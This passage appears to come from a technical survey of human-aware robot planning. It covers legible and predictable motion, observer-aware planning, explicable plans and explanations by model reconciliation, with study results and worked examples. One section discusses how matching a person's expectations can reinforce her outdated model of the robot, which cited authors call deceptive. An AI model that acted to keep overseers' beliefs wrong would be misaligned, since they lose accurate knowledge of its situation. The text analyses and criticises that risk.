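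In one example, a robot stacks lettered blocks, and the observer knows that it will spell either BASH or HABS. The efficient first move for both words is to put H on the table, so seeing that move wouldn't help her tell which word the robot is spelling. The robot picks up S instead, because that move is efficient only for BASH, and then builds ASH on top of the B. She quickly becomes more confident that the word is BASH. But B is now at the bottom of the stack, so the robot has to take the stack apart before it can spell the word.

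MacNally and colleagues' planner deliberately starts by selecting actions meant to convince the observer of the robot's goal, however far they take the robot from it. An ordinary planner can then take the robot to the goal. The first stage ends when the observer's belief in the true goal exceeds her belief in every other goal by at least one divided by the number of goals. With two goals, her belief in the true goal must be at least 0.75.

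They compared the transparent planner with LAMA, a conventional planner that ignores the observer, in nine simulated domains. Two of the simulated observers judged goals by comparing the costs of plans. For them, the transparent planner made its goal clear in 37% to 85% as many actions as LAMA, on average, depending on the domain. A third observer looked for landmarks, which are steps that any plan for a given goal must include. For this observer, the transparent planner did about as well as LAMA in five domains but needed 34% to 92% more actions in the other four, because its detours delayed the landmarks.

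The planner used a cost-based model of the observer throughout. If a robot's observer model is wrong, then, trying to be clear can make it less clear than a robot that simply does its task. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show which of the three observers people resemble most.

### Rewarding the robot for what the observer believes

Miura and Zilberstein put these methods into one framework in 2021, the observer-aware Markov decision process. It keeps the states, actions and transition probabilities of an ordinary Markov decision process and adds three things:

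- a set of types $\Theta$, which are the things the observer may be unsure about, such as the robot's goal or its abilities;
- a function $B$ that gives her assumed belief about the type after any history of states and actions;
- a reward $R(s, a, b)$ that depends on her belief $b$ as well as on the state and the action.

For legibility, the robot's reward at each step can be the negative distance between the human partner's belief and complete certainty in the robot's true goal. With two possible goals, the penalty is 0.71 per step when she gives the true goal a probability of 0.50, and only 0.17 when she gives it 0.88. Because the penalty applies at every step, convincing her early reduces it on all the later ones, so the reward favors early recognition without a separate weight like $f(t)$.

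In one of Miura and Zilberstein's test problems, a self-driving car approaches a crosswalk, and the pedestrian doesn't know whether the car is aware of her. If the car is aware, its most legible policy is to brake immediately and keep braking until it stops. In a variant, the question is whether the crosswalk is far enough from the pedestrian for the car to pass before she gets there. If it is, the legible policy is to speed up, which would make little sense for a car that soon had to stop.

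Types can also be abilities. If the observer doubts that a robot can handle an oddly shaped block, the robot can pick the block up and put it down again. If the reward has no other term, the robot may keep doing this indefinitely. Miura and Zilberstein reduce such behavior by adding a penalty for looking random. The penalty also shortened the detour in one of their mazes.

These problems are hard to solve because the best action depends on what the observer has already seen as well as on the current state. Miura and Zilberstein proved that with a Bayesian observer and a limited number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that all known exact methods can take exponentially long. Their exact search failed to solve some problems within the limits of one hour and two gigabytes of memory. UCT, a sampling method, improved on the policy that ignored the observer, except in one problem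 where that policy was already the best possible.

The framework also assumes that the observer is passive, that she sees every state and action, and that the robot knows how she interprets them. The first two assumptions do not fit a person working in the same kitchen very well.

### Observers who see only part of the scene

Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati's 2019 framework for task plans covers observers with limited sensing. Several actions can produce the same observation, as when someone in the next room hears a cupboard open but can't tell which one. The observer keeps track of every state that fits her observations. A plan is goal-legible to degree $j$ if, at the end, those states are compatible with at most $j$ of the candidate goals. At $j = 1$, only the true goal is left. The test uses no probabilities and applies only to the end of the plan, so ruling out a goal early doesn't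 make a plan more legible.

*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) extends Miura and Zilberstein's probabilistic framework to observers who cannot always see the robot. The robot still knows the full state, and it also knows what the observer has seen. The observer estimates where the robot could have gone while out of sight and corrects the estimate whenever it reappears. The paper also replaces the framework's fixed type with a target variable, whose value can change at every step. The target can be a goal that the robot switches partway through the task, or simply its next action.

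In one maze, the robot could be heading for any of three goals, and the observer sees only one row of cells. When the goal is on the left, the robot avoids the visible cell straight ahead because being seen there would suggest the middle goal. It shows itself in the leftmost visible cell, steps out of sight and comes back several times before moving on. In another maze, the robot has two routes to the same goal. It takes the shorter one if the observer always notices it in a visible cell. If she notices it only half the time, it takes the longer one, which has more visible cells.

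The clearer route is less efficient. When the robot in the first maze was heading for the middle goal, its movement cost was 0.18, compared with 0.11 for the shortest route. A robot that keeps moving in and out of view would probably also confuse a real person, as the most exaggerated reaching paths did. The observers in these mazes were simulated, and were modeled as assuming that the robot was simply taking an efficient route to its goal.

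### Plans whose first steps reveal the rest

An observer who already knows the goal may still need to know which route the robot will take, for example to stay out of its way. The observer can't always work this out by assuming the robot will take an efficient route. In the earlier grid example, where the goal is two cells to the right and two down, all six shortest routes are equally efficient and so have the same predictability score.

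Fisac and colleagues, in *Generating Plans That Predict Themselves*, proposed a different measure, which Miura and Zilberstein summarize. A plan is $t$-predictable to the extent that its first $t$ actions make the rest easy to guess. The robot chooses the plan that maximizes

$$P(a_{t+1}, \dots, a_T \mid a_1, \dots, a_t)$$

If the observer thinks all shortest routes in the grid are equally likely, this probability is one third after any first step. It rises to 1 after two steps right and to one half after one step right and one down, the two openings compared earlier. Comparing every possible plan quickly becomes impractical as plans get longer, so Fisac and colleagues' algorithm considers only a fixed number of the most efficient ones.

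Predicting a complete plan works poorly when actions can have chance outcomes, because nobody can know in advance which states will follow. Lepers and colleagues have the observer guess one step at a time, either the next action or the next state, and penalize the robot by the probability that the observer's best guess is wrong. With this penalty alone, the robot in one maze sat in a hidden cell and kept choosing "down", while the observer, who thought it was somewhere else, kept correctly predicting "down". The robot was perfectly predictable but never reached the goal. Adding a small penalty for each move fixed the problem.

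### Showing a person what the robot thinks she wants

In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot guesses what she is reaching for and helps. People with motor impairments can use such systems to pick up objects or feed themselves. The person chooses the goal but doesn't know whether the robot has guessed it. If a tissue and a cup lie in almost the same direction, efficient help toward the tissue looks like help toward the cup, so she keeps steering to be safe.

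Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, use legible motion to reveal the robot's guess. Their measure compares how likely a person would be to make the robot's movement $a_R$ if she wanted the guessed goal $\theta^*$ and if she wanted the most easily confused alternative:

$$\mathcal{L}(a_R) = \log \pi_H(a_R \mid s, \theta^*) - \log \max_{\theta \neq \theta^*} \pi_H(a_R \mid s, \theta)$$

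The robot chooses the movement with the highest sum of $\lambda \mathcal{L}$ and a term for getting close to the goal. Because the formula scores one movement at a time, the robot can recalculate it 30 times a second as the person steers. The robot takes more control when it is confident and near the goal. It takes over completely if the person lets go of the joystick.

Twenty people tried the system in a two-dimensional simulation with two targets very close together. Halfway through each of 300 trials, the program paused and participants reported whether they thought the robot had understood them and which goal they thought it had inferred. After separate trials, they also rated the system from 1 to 10.

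| | No legibility ($\lambda = 0$) | Medium ($\lambda = 5$) | High ($\lambda = 10$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said the robot had understood | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Named the inferred goal correctly | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Intuitiveness | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| Collaboration | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

Without legible motion, people correctly named the goal the robot had inferred only slightly more than half the time. Legible motion improved this greatly, but participants knew their own target and could have named it simply because they trusted the robot. The medium setting provided almost all of the benefit. Participants rated the high setting more intuitive but no better to collaborate with, possibly because some found it too assertive.

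Fifteen people then used a real six-jointed arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 centimeters apart. Legible motion reduced joystick effort by 27% and raised intuitiveness ratings from 5.08 to 8.25, but the task took 12% longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9). The extra time is probably worth it for someone who tires quickly at the controls.

Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident but wrong. Legible motion should make the mistake easier to notice, but it would also exaggerate the robot's movement toward the wrong goal.

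### Motion that changes the partner's choice

A partner who understands where the robot is going may change her own plan. Bo, Bejarano and colleagues (2026) tried to produce this effect in *Visual Proactivity*. Thirty people each carried an object to one of four places in a room, where a wheeled robot with a humanlike torso came to meet them. Depending on the condition, the robot followed the person's current position, headed for her predicted position, or (when "proactive") moved toward a point between the goal she seemed to have chosen and the goal nearest to itself. If she didn't respond, it could slow down and ask her to choose.

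In the recorded paths, people started toward an outer goal and then switched to an inner one, closer to the robot, without the robot speaking. This pattern accounted for 54% of the proactive trials to the inner goals. In another 30%, the robot gave way and went to the person's predicted goal, and in the remaining 16% it had to ask. Participants said significantly more often that the proactive robot had influenced their decisions, and they rated it higher for fluency and for proposing good solutions.

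However, the proactive trials took 8.3 seconds longer on average, and the study didn't confirm that people preferred the proactive robot overall. Bo and colleagues also argue that people saw its detours as intentional, because they were no more likely to say it was heading for the wrong goal than with the other two behaviors. Finding no difference on one question is weak evidence for that. One participant did say that the robot first seemed to be going to the wrong place and only later seemed to be guiding them.

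Bo and colleagues' controller combines two positions and relies on the person to notice the robot's preference. It doesn't estimate what she believes. If she changes course, she may have understood the robot's suggestion, or she may just be walking toward the robot to hand it the object. The handover happens at the nearer goal either way, but only in the first case has she learned anything about the robot's plan from its motion.

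### When early clarity doesn't help

Legible motion is based on the assumptions that the partner needs to know the goal and that she should know it as soon as possible. In *Planning with Partner Uncertainty Modeling for Efficient Information Revealing in Teamwork*, Lo, Short and Thomaz (2020) question both assumptions. A gesture that reveals information at the wrong moment can seem inappropriate or confuse the partner, and the robot wastes effort when it reveals information she can't use.

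Their planner models what the partner knows, what she will do as a result, and how much her ignorance will slow the team down. The robot reveals something only when the expected improvement in the team's performance is worth its effort. In their example, a robot is making dessert while a person cooks the main dish and is about to look for the salt. Pointing out everything in the kitchen would be a nuisance. But if the robot needs sugar from the cabinet where the salt is kept, it can take out the salt at the same time and leave it where she will see it.

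Lo and colleagues compared this planner with legible motion in a guidance task, where each participant walked with a robot to a destination that only the robot knew. Participants rated the new planner as high as or higher than legible motion on all 18 survey items. They found it more natural, more socially appropriate and more fluent to work with. They also rated it more predictable and clearer about its intent, even though legible motion is designed to make intent clear. One likely reason is that a follower walking with the robot has plenty of time to adjust, so an early exaggerated turn helps little. Legible motion may do better when a partner has to commit quickly.

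Legibility also depends on the number and arrangement of goals. Liu and colleagues tested only two targets, and they leave open how well their method works in clutter, with many candidates or with targets lined up in the same direction. If one cup stands directly behind another, every approach to the far cup also brings the hand closer to the near one for most of the way. Bo and colleagues cite work by Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues showing that robot motion becomes less legible in complex, cluttered surroundings. The robot can sometimes approach from the side, but with more goals, a path that rules out one is more likely to suggest another.

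Some facts are impossible for a robot to show through its choice of path. In the pasta task, the robot will set the table next whether it salted the water while the person was away or forgot to, so she can't tell from watching it lay out the plates whether the water is salted.

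## Explicable plans: acting as the human expects

Legible behavior shows a partner something new, while explicable behavior matches what she already expects, usually when she knows the goal.

Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, introduced the measure with the example of a robot that has to darken a bright room. It can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. For a robot that can't easily move around, breaking the bulbs may be the cheapest plan, but nobody in the room would expect it. Zhang and colleagues' planner avoids such plans by looking for the plan $\pi$ that minimizes

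$$\mathrm{cost}(\pi) + w \cdot \mathrm{dist}(\pi, \pi_h)$$

Here $\pi$ must be valid in the robot's own model, $\pi_h$ is the plan the human expects based on her mental model, and $w$ is the weight the robot gives to meeting her expectations. Suppose a robot has to deliver a laptop and a cup of coffee, and she expects two trips. Carrying both in one trip has a cost of 10 and a distance of 0.5 from the expected plan, while making two trips has a cost of 16 and a distance of 0. The robot makes two trips once $w$ exceeds 12.

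### Measuring the distance

Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, used three distance measures from earlier planning research. The action distance compares the sets of actions $A(\pi)$ and $A(\pi_h)$ in the two plans:

$$\delta_A = 1 - \frac{|A(\pi) \cap A(\pi_h)|}{|A(\pi) \cup A(\pi_h)|}$$

It is 0 if the plans contain the same actions and 1 if they have none in common. The causal link distance applies the same formula to causal links, which are cases where one action makes a fact true and the next action needs that fact. The state distance compares the situations the plans pass through, step by step. If $d(s_k, s_k^h)$ is the share of facts on which the two plans differ after step $k$, and the plans have $n$ and $n'$ steps with $n \geq n'$, then

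$$\delta_S = \frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{n'} d(s_k, s_k^h) + n - n'\right]$$

so every step without a counterpart counts as a complete mismatch.

One of the test cases shows why a single measure isn't enough. A self-driving car changes lanes in three sideways moves and then turns on its signal, but people expect the signal first. Suppose a state records only the car's position and whether the signal is on, and that people regard the signal as a condition for the first move.

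| Measure | Signal last, compared with signal first |
|---|---|
| Action distance | 0 |
| Causal link distance | 0.33 |
| State distance | 0.75 |

The action distance ignores order, so by that measure the car has done exactly what people expected.

A simpler option is to measure how much more the robot's plan would cost than the best plan in the human's model. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that this works only if the robot knows her costs and she judges plans by cost alone.

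### Searching with a known model of the human

Kulkarni and colleagues wrote the human's model by hand. For the car, they asked 20 licensed drivers how it should behave and adopted the majority answers. All 20 wanted it to signal before changing lanes. The researchers left out two questions on which the drivers were divided, including whether the car should signal when it drifts from the center of its lane.

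The drivers also watched simulated plans and marked each action as explicable or not. A plan's score was the fraction of its actions marked explicable. The researchers then trained a regression model to predict this score from the three distances. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, accounted for 90% of the variation in the car scores and 75% in a second task. Ridge regression, a linear method, accounted for only 54% and 31%, so people's judgments don't seem to be a weighted sum of the distances. The samples were small, with 159 scored plans for the car and 40 for the second task.

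The planner uses the predicted score to guide its search, but it can't stop at the first plan it finds, because each added action can raise or lower a plan's score. For example, a car that turns left and parks has done nothing odd until it switches on its left signal after parking. An unpromising start can also lead to a good plan. The search therefore continues through all loop-free plans up to a cost limit and keeps any that score better.

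In tests on 13 new driving problems, 10 people scored the explicable plans higher than the most efficient plans every time. In seven of the problems, the explicable plan was less efficient. The second task used a Fetch robot that delivered drinks, parcels and electronic devices on a tray. The most efficient plans put drinks and devices together, and some stacked cups on devices. The explicable plans used separate trips, and nine people scored them higher.

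In the delivery task, the human's expectation was arguably better than the robot's plan. A cup can tip over and ruin a laptop, and the robot's costs didn't include this risk. When the two models differ, the human is sometimes right, and explicable planning can then make up for something missing from the robot's model.

### Learning which actions make sense to people

Zhang and colleagues' original method assumes that people make sense of a plan by assigning each action to a larger task, and it does not use an explicit model of the human. In their example, a rover collects boxes, stores them and observes certain locations, so an observer can label its actions "collect", "store" or "observe". If the rover drives to one place and straight back for no apparent reason, the observer has no label for the return trip, so that action is inexplicable. The explicability of a plan is the fraction of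 its actions that receive a label.

The robot learns to predict these labels from examples. Zhang and colleagues used a conditional random field, a statistical model that labels each item in a sequence while taking neighboring items into account. Its inputs were each action and the resulting state, though the method could also use the smoothness of a movement or the robot's distance from the person. A planner then combines the predicted labels with its usual estimate of the remaining cost.

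They first tested the method in simulation, where a fixed rule stood in for the human labeler. The predicted scores were rough, generally between 50% and 150% of the true ones, but the planner still found significantly more explicable plans than a conventional planner. A version that optimized the predictability of the next task produced plans averaging 24.6 steps, compared with 23.1 for the conventional planner.

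In the experiment with people, a real robot built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took more effort to lift, but they looked the same as the light ones, and only the robot could tell them apart by their markers. In one test, a heavy block stood at the side of the table. The plan that took the least effort left it there and built on top of it with the light blocks. The explicable plan moved the heavy block, which took fewer actions but more effort.

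Renaming the blocks expanded the training set from 23 problems to about 15,000 examples. Thirteen people then watched videos of two plans for each of eight new problems, labeled every action and rated how comprehensible each plan was.

| | Cheapest plan | Explicable plan |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that people could label | 77.8% | 97.3% |
| Comprehensibility, from 1 to 10 | 6.92 | 9.65 |

Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). However, the researchers chose test problems in which the most efficient plan was likely to look odd. In the training set, the most efficient plan was also the most explicable in 19 of the 23 problems, so the average benefit in ordinary use would probably be much smaller. The study also used only one label, "building tower", and the participants had no work of their own to do with the robot.

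Chakraborti and colleagues object to the measure because someone can assign a task to an action without having expected it. In the room with the bright lights, anyone could label breaking the bulbs "darken the room". The method would reject that plan only if its human labelers left the action unlabeled because it shocked them.

*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) uses people's expectations to decide when a robot should speak. The robot chooses actions from explicit beliefs, goals and intentions. For each action, it keeps a list of the next actions people would expect, based on the order they gave the robot, on actions that often go together (such as opening a door and going through it) and on sequences they have already seen. If its next action isn't on the list, the robot explains the action and adds it to the list. For example, if a robot unexpectedly drives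 to the dishwasher, its explanation should include that the door is closed and that the robot is going to open it. This method is much simpler than learning a full mental model, but it assumes that people will expect an action after seeing it once.

### Changing the workspace

Sometimes no practical plan matches what people expect. *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) describes a restaurant where a robot carries food from the kitchen to two booths. Customers expect it to pass between two tables, but it can't, so it takes what looks like a pointless detour. The owner can put up barriers that visibly close the gap, so that customers expect the route the robot already takes.

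The barriers cost money once, while odd or inefficient behavior has a cost every time. For a task that the robot repeats $T$ times, Kulkarni and colleagues minimize a weighted sum of three terms:

$$\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}\, IE \;+\; \text{cost of the changes} \;+\; T \cdot \text{cost of the robot's plan}$$

$IE$ is the inexplicability score, which grows exponentially with the difference in cost between the robot's plan and the best plan in the human's model. The fraction in front of it represents people getting used to odd behavior. With $\gamma = 0.9$, ten repetitions count as only about 6.5 surprises.

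The method chose among the 64 combinations of six possible barriers. When the robot served each customer once, the method chose no barriers. When it served the same customers up to ten times, the method chose barriers that made the roundabout route fully explicable.

More repetitions don't always favor a change, however. In a simulated truck-delivery problem, observers thought that packages could be loaded wherever the driver was. The available changes required the driver to get out first, which made the plans easier to understand but longer. The method chose such changes for a single delivery but not for 50. Going from 10 repetitions to 50 multiplies the robot's extra work by five but increases the total surprise by only about half, because Kulkarni and colleagues assumed that people stop noticing. The result depends heavily on how quickly real people get used to a robot's odd behavior,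 which they didn't measure.

In simulated block stacking, the changes lowered the average inexplicability score by 85% and raised plan cost by about 10%. In a grid problem, they lowered the average score by 59% without raising the robot's plan cost. The grid average is unreliable because the score is exponential. Before any change, the mean was 3,572 with a standard deviation of 12,044, so a few extreme problems probably account for most of it.

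Kulkarni and colleagues note that, in practice, the changes in these simulations might mean telling people about a new rule, for example that the robot can't move diagonally at certain places, which would be explicit communication delivered once in advance. The restaurant barriers work without a message, although customers still don't learn that the robot couldn't have used the gap anyway. The formula includes the cost of the robot's plan to rule out trivial solutions such as locking the robot in a cage, which would make its behavior perfectly explicable but prevent it from serving anyone.

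### What explicable behavior communicates

Sreedharan and colleagues class legible behavior as "model-communication," which changes the human's mental model, and explicable behavior as "model-following," which conforms to it.

They also describe explicability in terms of Bayesian inference. The observer assumes that either her present model of the robot is right or something is going on that she hasn't thought of. After seeing a plan, she updates her confidence in her present model by Bayes' rule, and the most explicable plan is the one that makes this confidence highest. The robot's true model limits which plans it can carry out, but she doesn't use it in her update. The robot therefore succeeds by making her more confident in her present model, even if that model is wrong.

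The lettered blocks from the work on transparent planning show how explicability differs from legibility. Putting H on the table is the efficient start for both BASH and HABS, so it looks normal to an observer who knows the word but doesn't help one who doesn't know it to identify it. Building ASH on top of B suggests BASH to someone who is unsure, but it puzzles someone who already knows the word, because the robot will have to take the stack apart.

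Acting as people expect seems to reduce their confusion. In an experiment reported in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), 27 people played a commander who judged a search-and-rescue robot's routes using a map that might be out of date. They could give up a few points to get an explanation. They asked for one considerably less often when the route was the best one on their own map, but they still asked about a third of the time. The researchers attribute this partly to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and partly to people being unable to reliably work out the best route. So a plan can puzzle people even when it matches their model exactly.

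The effect on false beliefs is more worrying. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) describes a hypothetical Mars rover that can now carry all its samples at once. A Martian who has been spying on it has an outdated model of the rover, and thinks it must collect and report soil and rock samples before it can take a picture. Once in position, the rover only needs to take the picture, but to meet the Martian's expectations it would also carry out five unnecessary actions.

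Those five actions are also evidence for the wrong model. Suppose the Martian is 70% sure of the old model and thinks a rover with the new abilities would skip the extra steps nine times out of ten. After watching the rover perform them, the Martian should be about 96% sure of the old model. Kulkarni and colleagues (2016) acknowledge this possibility and describe reinforcing wrong expectations as an extreme case in which the robot is being deceptive.

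*Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) takes a more favorable view. It treats interpretable behavior and spoken explanations as complementary ways to reduce the difference between the robot's model and what the user expects of the robot, and holds that behavior the user expects needs no further explanation. This is reasonable if the user's expectations are correct, but if they are wrong, matching them removes the surprise that might have prompted the user to ask a question, and the difference is not reduced.

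The consequences of a misunderstanding depend on what the person does next. A restaurant customer can safely misunderstand how a robot gets around tables. But in the pasta task, a person who wrongly believes the water is unsalted expects the robot to salt it. A planner that scored plans only by their distance from the person's expectations would have the robot salt the water again.

### The commander with an old map

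Kambhampati (2019), in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, gives a search-and-rescue example. A robot is inside a damaged building, and its commander is outside with a map from before the disaster. She expects the robot to take the shortest path, but debris has blocked it. The robot can clear the debris and take that path, or it can take the best remaining route and tell her that the shortest one is blocked. If it clears the debris without telling her, her map becomes correct again at that spot, but she never learns there was an obstacle and may underestimate how long the next trip will take.

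Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati demonstrated a more complicated version on a real robot. Rubble had closed some passages, and collapsed walls had opened others. The robot's best route went through the new openings. When the planner gave most weight to short explanations, the robot instead cleared rubble from a corridor to stay closer to the route the commander expected. Even then, it had to send her one message, because a passage on her expected route was completely closed. The robot did extra work, and the commander still didn't know about the new openings, so she would leave them out if she later had to plan a rescue team's route through the building.

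Such detours can add a lot to a route's cost. In the experiment with 27 people, the explicable routes had an average cost of 16, compared with 5.5 for the robot's best routes. The two averages cover different mixes of maps, so they allow only a rough comparison.

A robot's unexpected route can sometimes show a person that her map is wrong, without any explanation. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues point out that someone who sees a robot drive through a corridor she thought was blocked can conclude that it is clear of rubble. To justify the best route in the demonstration, the robot told the commander that two passages had opened and one had closed. If she had been able to follow its position on her map, she could have worked out the two openings herself. The closure is harder to infer, because a robot that avoids a passage may have found a better route.

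## Explaining a plan by correcting the human's model of it

When the robot tells the commander that two passages have opened and one has closed, it explains its route by model reconciliation. The robot keeps its best plan and corrects the parts of her mental model that make the plan look wrong. Chakraborti and colleagues introduced the method in 2017. Earlier planners had mostly justified plans in terms of their own models. That may satisfy a programmer who knows the model well, but it won't help a commander whose map differs from the robot's.

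The robot looks for the cheapest set of corrections $\mathcal{E}$ that makes its plan $\pi^*$ optimal in her updated model:

$$\min_{\mathcal{E}} C(\mathcal{E}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi^*, \mathcal{M}^R_h + \mathcal{E}) = C^*_{\mathcal{M}^R_h + \mathcal{E}}$$

The left side of the condition is the cost of the robot's plan in the human's updated model, and the right side is the cost of the best plan in that model. A plan that is impossible in her model has infinite cost. A correction can add a missing fact or remove a false one, but it must agree with the robot's model. Chakraborti and colleagues give every correction a cost of 1, so the explanation with the lowest cost is the one with the fewest corrections.

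### Finding the smallest explanation

Their example is a Fetch robot that has to carry a block to another place. It can topple over if it drives with its arm out and its torso raised. Its plan therefore has four steps: pick up the block, tuck in the arm, move, and put down the block. The person watching expects only three steps, without the tuck. She knows that the robot can tuck its arm and that it can crouch, which lowers its torso, but she doesn't know three facts:

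1. The robot can move only with its arm tucked.
2. The robot can move only with its torso lowered.
3. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

If every action costs 1, the robot's plan looks like this to her after each possible explanation:

| Facts the robot tells her | Best plan in her updated model | How the robot's plan looks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 steps | One step too long |
| 1 | 4 steps | Optimal |
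| 2 | 4 steps, with a crouch and no tuck | Invalid, because the torso seems to be raised |
| 3 | 3 steps | One step too long |
| 1 and 2 | 5 steps, with a tuck and a crouch | Invalid, because the torso seems to be raised |
| 1 and 3 | 4 steps | Optimal |
| 2 and 3 | 4 steps, with a tuck or a crouch | Optimal, though tied |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 4 steps | Optimal |

The search starts from her present model and tries smaller sets of corrections before larger ones. For each set, it solves the planning problem in the corrected model and checks whether any plan beats the robot's. Here it stops at fact 1, which is a minimally complete explanation. "Complete" means that the robot's plan is optimal in her corrected model.

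A minimally complete explanation can fail once the human learns another true fact. Suppose the robot tells her fact 1, and she later reads in the manual that the torso must be down before the robot moves (fact 2). Knowing both facts, she thinks the robot has to tuck and then crouch, so a plan that made sense to her before now looks invalid. A monotonic explanation stays valid whichever of the remaining differences she learns about later. In this example, the shortest monotonic explanations contain two facts, either 1 and 3 or 2 and 3.

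The search for a monotonic explanation starts from the robot's model and looks for the largest set of facts that the robot can safely leave out. If leaving out a fact makes the plan look invalid, the search can skip every larger set that also leaves it out. A robot that works with someone for months probably needs monotonic explanations more than a robot that answers a single question does.

Listing all three facts would do little harm here, but real models can differ in many ways unrelated to the plan. Each extra fact takes time to send and can distract a commander running a rescue operation. Chakraborti and colleagues used simulations to measure how much an explanation could leave out, randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the human's model in three standard planning problems.

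| | All differences | Minimally complete | Shortest monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block stacking | 10 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 5 |
| Mars rover | 10 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| Package delivery | 5 | 4 to 5 | 4 to 5 |

In package delivery, nearly every difference affected the plan, so there was little to leave out. Another method tested lists only the differences that concern actions in the robot's plan. It is easy to compute, but it needed 9 or 10 facts in the rover problems, and it can still fail because the person may have in mind a better plan that uses other actions.

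Finding the shortest explanation is slow. Ten differences between the models allow 1,024 sets of corrections, and checking each set means solving a planning problem. In one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. A faster version checks only that, after the corrections, the plan works, every action contributes to it, and either the plan has improved or the one the human expected has failed. In two delivery problems, this version returned three facts when a complete explanation needed five. *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020) restates the problem in logic and reports much faster results when explanations are long or the models differ a lot.

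### Answering "why not that plan?"

A minimally complete explanation defends the robot's plan against every alternative in the person's model. People usually have one alternative in mind, which researchers call the foil, and ask a contrastive question: "Why this plan and not that one?" If $\hat{\Pi}$ is the set of foils she raises, the robot only has to satisfy

$$C(\pi^*, \mathcal{M}^R_h + \mathcal{E}) \leq C(\pi', \mathcal{M}^R_h + \mathcal{E}) \quad \text{for every } \pi' \in \hat{\Pi}$$

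Suppose the commander's map shows three routes shorter than the robot's, and rubble blocks all of them. A minimally complete explanation has to mention all three. If she asks only why the robot isn't using the east corridor, the robot only needs to tell her that it is blocked. She may then ask about the other two, so the conversation could be longer than the full explanation.

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) answers a person's questions about a plan without correcting her model. It treats each question as an extra constraint on the planning problem. If she asks why the robot didn't use the lift, the planner searches for a plan that does, and she can compare the two. The method doesn't require information about her beliefs, but the comparison may not reveal a false belief she has about the lift.

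The robot can also learn something about a person from the foil she raises. *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (2018) assumes that the person has a simplified version of the robot's model, which lacks some facts but contains no false ones. Every plan that works in the robot's model then also works in hers, so the robot only has to show her why her alternative fails. It does this by adding the fewest missing facts that rule the alternative out. Someone who has never thought about the Fetch robot's arm might ask why it doesn't just drive off with the block, and the robot would only need to add the fact about tucking. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that this works even if the robot underestimates what she knows. The approach doesn't work as well if she has false beliefs, because the robot's own plan may then look invalid to her too.

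### When the robot doesn't know the human's model

The formula requires the human's model, which a robot rarely has. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledged this in 2017 but assumed the model was known to concentrate on generating explanations. Much of the later work tries to remove this assumption.

One approach is to plan for every model the person might have. In an example from Sreedharan and colleagues, the robot is unsure what the commander believes about two paths, about whether the robot can use its hand, and about whether clearing rubble requires one. These four unknowns give 16 possible models. The robot looks for a single explanation, called a conformant explanation, that makes its plan optimal in all of them.

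It builds two models instead of checking all 16. Every uncertain fact makes the task as easy as possible in the most permissive model and as hard as possible in the strictest. If the plan works in the strictest model, it works in all of them. If no other plan beats it in the most permissive model, where the alternatives are easiest, none does in the others.

The disadvantage is that the robot may tell the commander things she already knows, as it does in the example when it tells her that clearing rubble requires a hand. To avoid this, the robot can first ask a question, such as whether she knows that a certain path has collapsed. If she does, its plan may already be optimal in every model she could still have, in which case it needs no further explanation. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) uses probabilities instead of a list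 of possible models and gives a higher score to explanations whose contents the human already finds believable.

*Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) replaces an explicit human model with predictions learned from people's feedback. The system predicts whether someone who has received certain messages will find a step of the plan acceptable. The robot then sends the messages that take the least effort to communicate and should make every step acceptable. As with the learned labels in explicable planning, the predictions may not fit a particular individual.

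The robot can also learn about the person by talking with her. In *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), the person and the system exchange arguments until she understands the decision. *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* (2024) uses such a dialogue to estimate what she believes. These methods seem more realistic than preparing a complete model of her in advance, but they need a partner who has time to talk.

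### Using the human's words

A correction helps only if the person understands its terms. Many AI systems learn their models from data, and such a model may contain nothing that corresponds to an idea like "the path is blocked". In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) built explanations from concepts that users supply. They tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which a character has to reach a key without touching a skull.

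Users name concepts such as "on a ladder" or "skull on the left" and give examples of game states where each is present or absent. The system trains a classifier to recognize each concept. Suppose a user asks why the character jumps over the skull when it could simply walk left. The system can tell from the game that walking left fails, and it finds a reason in four steps:

1. It lists every concept that is absent at the moment of failure. Any of them might be a missing precondition.
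2. It samples similar game states and tries walking left in each.
3. Whenever walking left succeeds in a state where a listed concept is absent, it removes that concept from the list, because the action evidently doesn't require it.
4. It offers one of the remaining concepts as the explanation, in this case that there must be no skull on the left.

If the list becomes empty, the users' vocabulary is missing the concept that matters. The method can also explain why an alternative's cost is too high. In a modified version of the game where the character can attack the skull, the explanation is that attacking when the skull is on the left has a cost of at least 500, while the character's whole plan has a cost of 20.

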